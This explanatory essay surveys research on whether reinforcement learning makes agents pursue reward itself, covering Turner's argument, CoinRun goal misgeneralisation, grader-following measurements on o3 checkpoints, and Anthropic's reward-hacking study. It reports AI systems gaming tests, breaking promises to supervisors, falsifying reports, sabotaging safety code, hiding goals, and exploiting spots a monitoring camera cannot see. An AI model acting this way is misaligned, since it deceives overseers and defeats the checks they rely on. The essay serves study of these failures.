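A pizza robot that passes its tests on the spare oven may still behave badly in another restaurant, depending on what it learned in training. It may have learned to serve pizzas as a way to raise the count that determines its reward, to get pizzas to customers, or to repeat a series of movements that happened to end with a served pizza in every kitchen it trained in. Its behaviour in those kitchens would look the same in all three cases. Researchers disagree about which of these training tends to produce, and especially about whether agents come to pursue reward itself.

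### Two views of what training produces

On one view, enough training tends to produce a *reward-seeker*, an agent that works out what will earn reward and does that. Suppose a language model trains on 100 tasks, and the *grader*, the program that scores its answers, makes a mistake on five of them. A model that always does what its developers intended earns reward on 95 tasks, while one that always does what the grader rewards earns it on all 100. Training favours the second model on the five misgraded tasks and neither model on the rest, where they behave identically. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues add in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) that doing what the grader rewards works under almost any reward function, so a model can use the same strategy in many different tasks.

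*Reward is not the optimization target* (Turner, 2022) argues that reward strengthens the computations that led to it, and does not necessarily make an agent want reward. Suppose a person presses a button to reward a robot each time it puts rubbish in a bin. When the reward arrives, the robot's network has been processing rubbish, bins and arm movements, so the update mostly strengthens those computations. It strengthens a plan to get the button pressed only if the robot was already acting on such a plan. Turner suggests calling reward a "cognition-updater", which sounds much less like something an agent would want.

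Turner accepts that training selects for agents that earn a lot of reward, but argues that it selects just as strongly for everything that correlates with reward. If a robot earns reward only at a goal, and the goal is the only red object in the room, training favours approaching red objects as much as seeking reward. Evolution likewise selected for reproduction without producing animals that care only about reproducing.

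Some learning methods have been proven to eventually find the policy with the highest return, but the proofs assume very thorough exploration. Turner points out that if these proofs applied to people, everyone would inevitably go and take a sufficiently rewarding drug, even if it were on the other side of the world. An agent that cares about clearing rubbish can also foresee that pressing the reward button would make it care less about rubbish, so it has a reason not to press it.

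Turner limits the argument to methods like REINFORCE, which adjust action probabilities directly. He expects agents to develop a weaker, secondary interest in reward. He also withdrew an early claim that reward always strengthens the computations that came before it. The pizza robot's failed run was a counterexample, because the robot had only waited, yet the run made it more likely to pick up the cutter.

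The argument has two gaps that matter for language models. First, Turner had not analysed models trained on large amounts of text before reward training, which may already have learned what a grader is. Second, even a simple training method can produce a network that plans ahead, and such a network could plan to get reward.

### What each view predicts

The views make different predictions when the reward and the designer's purpose come apart. Suppose a sensor at the serving hatch counts the pizzas, and the robot has stopped learning:

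| New situation | Robot that seeks reward | Robot that aims to serve pizzas | Robot that aims to cut pizzas |
|---|---|---|---|
| The sensor is off, and the robot knows it | Stops serving | Serves | Cuts, and may not serve |
| A button adds 1 to the count | Presses the button | Ignores the button | Ignores the button |
| The pizza arrives already sliced | Serves it | Serves it | Cuts it again |

The first view predicts the robot in the second column. Turner's view allows either of the others, depending on which computations the rewards strengthened.

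The button is more dangerous while the robot is still learning. If the robot bumps into it and receives a reward of 10, the usual update makes pressing it more likely, whatever the robot's goal was before. Turner therefore recommends keeping the button out of reach until the robot can predict the effects of pressing it.

### A correct reward and the wrong goal

The robot that aims to cut pizzas is an example of *goal misgeneralisation*, in which an agent learns a goal that matches the intended one in training but differs elsewhere. The best-known experiment uses CoinRun, a video game in which the player runs and jumps through a level to reach a coin. In 2022 Lauro Langosco and colleagues trained an agent by rewarding it for reaching the coin, which was always at the right-hand end of the level. When they moved the coin, the agent still avoided the obstacles skilfully, but it ran to the right-hand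 end and often ignored the coin.

The reward function was correct, since it rewarded only the coin. But during training, going to the end of the level earned the same reward as going to the coin, so the reward could not teach the agent to do one rather than the other. Putting the coin in random places in a small share of the training levels greatly reduced the problem.

The CoinRun result supports Turner's point that training for reward also selects for whatever accompanies the reward. It is weaker evidence about language models, because the CoinRun agent was a small network that had no knowledge of how it was scored.

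Steven Byrnes, who studies the safety of AI that might learn as the brain does, gives a human example in *Reward Function Design* (2025). Many people refuse to try a highly addictive drug, even though it would produce a large reward in the brain, because they choose according to what they have learned to value, and they don't value becoming an addict. Some people who are already addicted to opioids take naltrexone, which in effect changes their own reward function. This is sensible for the person, but an AI agent that did the same would be overriding its designer's reward function. A bad plan normally earns a low reward, which improves the agent's value estimates for next time, but this correction comes too late if the agent has already edited the reward function.

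The pizza robot can develop the wrong goal even with the task reward alone. Suppose every pizza in training arrives whole, γ is 0.95, and the robot is then given its first sliced pizza. As calculated earlier, the task reward favours serving it at once. But in training, whenever a pizza was on the board, the next step was to pick up the cutter, so the robot may cut it anyway.

Sub-task rewards increase this risk. If cutting earns a reward of 2, the robot gets it even in runs where it never serves the pizza, and it may come to value cutting for its own sake. It might then cut a pizza for a customer who asked for a whole one. Fading out the bonus won't necessarily remove the habit if every pizza in training still needs cutting. Potential-based shaping doesn't solve this either, because its guarantee covers only the task the designer specified, and a policy that is optimal when every pizza arrives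 whole can still do the wrong thing with one that is already sliced.

The designer can identify the fault by calculating the return in the new situation. If the robot gets a bonus of 2 for cutting, cutting a sliced pizza again raises the return, so the designer should change the reward. Without the bonus, cutting again lowers the return, so the reward is fine and the designer should add sliced pizzas to the training.

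### Measuring whether a model follows its grader

If a language model writes a program that just returns the answers its tests expect, the cheating alone doesn't show whether the model reasoned about the grader or learned a trick that worked before. Højmark and colleagues therefore measured how much a model's behaviour changes when its beliefs about the grader change.

They made two copies of a model and trained each on thousands of invented documents, such as memos, news articles and style guides. In the first copy's documents, the grader prefers one coding style and users prefer another. In the second copy's documents, the preferences are the other way round. Both copies then did the same programming tasks. The basic measure is:

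gap = (share using style A when the grader prefers A and users prefer B) − (share using style A when the grader prefers B and users prefer A)

If the two shares are 80% and 30%, the gap is 50 percentage points in the grader's favour. A negative gap is in the users' favour.

Describing two opposed preferences avoids a problem from early trials, in which the documents described only one. A model trained to please OpenAI's leadership learned from those documents that EU law favoured a certain style, and concluded that the leadership must favour it too. The researchers also kept the preferences out of the prompt, because a model may recognise that it is being tested if the prompt states them. One model wrote that it would side with users because graders would reward that.

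One test of the method used three versions of OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b, one trained to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. The method mostly identified the right target, but the version trained to please users still leaned slightly towards the grader on three of four sets of tasks. The original model had also leaned towards the grader, so a change in how far a model leans is more informative than how far it leans overall.

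The main experiment used four saved copies, or checkpoints, from different stages of a reinforcement learning run for OpenAI's o3, without safety training. On choices such as single or double quotation marks, later checkpoints sided more strongly with the grader on average. Their choices changed much less in conflicts that did not involve the grader. The increase was clear on two of the four main sets of tasks, but results were mixed on the other two.

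Another test involved honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor that it would not use a file-editing tool, but it could complete the task only by using it. The documents set a grader that rewarded finishing the task against leadership that wanted honesty, or the reverse. These are the shares of runs in which the model broke its promise:

| Checkpoint | Grader rewards finishing the task | Grader rewards honesty | Gap |
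|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late checkpoint had broken its promise about as often before it read any documents, so it was the belief that the grader rewarded honesty that changed its behaviour. A test in which the model could falsify reports showed a similar pattern.

Højmark and colleagues also tested models that other researchers had trained to cheat. When the models chose between two ways of writing loops, the average gap in the grader's favour rose from 33 to 86 points for gpt-oss-120b, but only from 2 to 15 points for Kimi K2.5. They also cite Anthropic's work on Claude Fable 5, in which suppressing the model's internal representation of the grader changed its behaviour and lowered its training reward.

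This is good evidence that some language models use their beliefs about the grader to decide what to do. It doesn't show that they value reward for its own sake, the claim Turner mainly disputes, because a model that pleased its grader only to avoid retraining would produce the same gap. The o3 results also come from one training run without safety training, so they don't show how the released model behaves.

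The effect may not be general. vigji (2026), in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, tried to replicate it with Olmo 3, an open model with published checkpoints from before and after its training on automatically checked answers, but did not find it. The models and their training differ in many ways, so it isn't clear why.

### Why varied training may favour reward-seeking

Moving the coin in some CoinRun levels helped agents learn to pursue it, because it was no longer always at the end of the level. Varied training is the usual remedy for goal misgeneralisation, but it may make reward-seeking more likely.

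Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues at several organisations, introduces a mathematical framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. It predicts that, for a fixed amount of computation, more varied training favours strategies that work across many environments. Suppose a model has 1,000 practice runs. If they all take place in one environment, a trick that works only there can be reinforced 1,000 times. If they are spread evenly over 100 environments, such a trick can be reinforced only ten times, while a strategy that works everywhere, such as working out what the grader rewards, can still be reinforced in all 1,000 runs.

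*Physics of RL* explores the conditions for this in a simpler model, which divides a language model's attempts into those that reason about reward and those that don't. In simulations, more variety led to more reward-seeking if reasoning about reward gave better results on average from the start and carried over to new environments at least as well as ordinary skills did. Even when such reasoning was rare at first, enough variety could make it dominant. But the model assumes that getting better at a task with one kind of attempt doesn't help with the other kind, which its author considers probably unrealistic.

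A model's abilities and habits before this training also affect what it learns. Geodesic's *toy models of initialisation effects on rl dynamics* examines this effect, including through rich-get-richer dynamics. If a model already tends to follow its user's instructions carefully, varied training could strengthen that habit rather than reward-seeking, since following instructions also works in many environments. Skills such as arithmetic are also useful across tasks without having anything to do with seeking reward.

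### Wider effects of learned cheating

A reward for cheating on one task can also affect behaviour on others. In Anthropic's *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (November 2025), researchers gave a model information about ways to cheat on programming tests, then trained it in real coding environments where those methods worked. One method was to end the program with a success signal before the tests could fail.

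Once the model had learned to cheat, it also behaved worse in situations where nobody had rewarded bad behaviour. When asked to work on code for AI safety research, it tried to sabotage the work in 12% of runs. When asked simple questions about its goals, it reasoned about hiding them in about half of its answers. Further training on ordinary conversations made it behave well in conversation, but it still misbehaved in some tasks where it acted as an agent.

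In another version, the researchers told the model during training that cheating was acceptable. It still cheated almost every time it could, but its wider misbehaviour fell by 75–90%. The reward for cheating was the same, so the difference must have come from what the model learned about the meaning of its actions. This fits Turner's view that the effect of a reward depends on the computations it strengthens. The experiment does not show how often this happens in normal training, because the researchers supplied the cheating methods and chose environments where those methods would work.

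### Whether reward design should be its own field

In *We need a field of Reward Function Design* (2025), Byrnes argues that researchers pay far too little attention to what rewards should measure. The reward function is a tiny part of a program but has a huge effect. If AlphaZero received +1 for losing and −1 for winning, it would become extremely good at losing. Yet a 300-page textbook on reinforcement learning may spend only a few paragraphs on choosing the reward, and neuroscientists study how the brain learns from rewards much more than how it produces them. Byrnes thinks an agent with the wrong reward function would be indifferent to whether people live or die, so he wants a research field to find reward functions that would make a powerful agent care about people's welfare, or to show that none exist.

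The problem is hard partly because a penalty for lying only punishes the lies that are caught. The same applies to penalizing a pizza robot for serving pizzas it has dropped on the floor. Suppose serving a pizza earns a reward of 10, and a camera detects one dropped pizza in 20. If the penalty is below 200, the robot earns more on average by serving a dropped pizza than by throwing it away. Even with a much larger penalty, a robot that learned where the camera couldn't see would still earn 10 for each dropped pizza it served there.

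Byrnes therefore favours research on rewards that depend partly on what happens inside the agent. He thinks the human brain has such rewards, and that they help explain why people often follow social norms when nobody is watching. But a designer would need a reliable way to read the agent's internal states. As with penalties for written reasoning, training might also teach the agent to avoid detection without changing its behaviour.

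Deciding how much to train an agent is another problem, and Byrnes doesn't claim to have a solution. More training fits the agent's motives more closely to the reward function, including its mistakes, but an agent with less training may keep motives that only roughly match the reward and lead to bad choices in new situations.

Byrnes expects future AI to learn mainly from reward, as he believes people do, and some critics dispute his reasons. He points out that a person can learn to drive in about 30 hours, while teaching an AI took dozens of experts, 15 years and $5 billion. Commenters on his essay reply that a learner driver already has years of experience of the world, and that people have spent more than a century adapting cars, roads and traffic rules to human drivers. One commenter concludes that these advantages explain much more of the gap than the brain's reward function does. Byrnes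 acknowledges that neuroscientists disagree about whether the brain uses reinforcement learning, partly because they define the term differently.

Turner's essay recommends that researchers ask how to build good patterns of thought in an agent, rather than look for a reward function that would be safe to maximise, since the trained agent probably won't maximise it. Designers would still have to choose rewards, but they would judge each one by the habits it produces in training as well as by the behaviour that earns the most reward.

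The charge of neglect is also too broad, since researchers have studied reward shaping since the 1990s and more recent work tests whether rewards match people's preferences. Most of this work is about getting an agent to do a particular task, but Byrnes is asking what would make an agent care about people when they can't check its work. Another commenter thinks the proposal also applies to language models, because their rewards increasingly come from a second model that interprets written principles. This commenter thinks most alignment research on language models examines how a few existing reward schemes work, and that researchers could also try different ones and compare the results.
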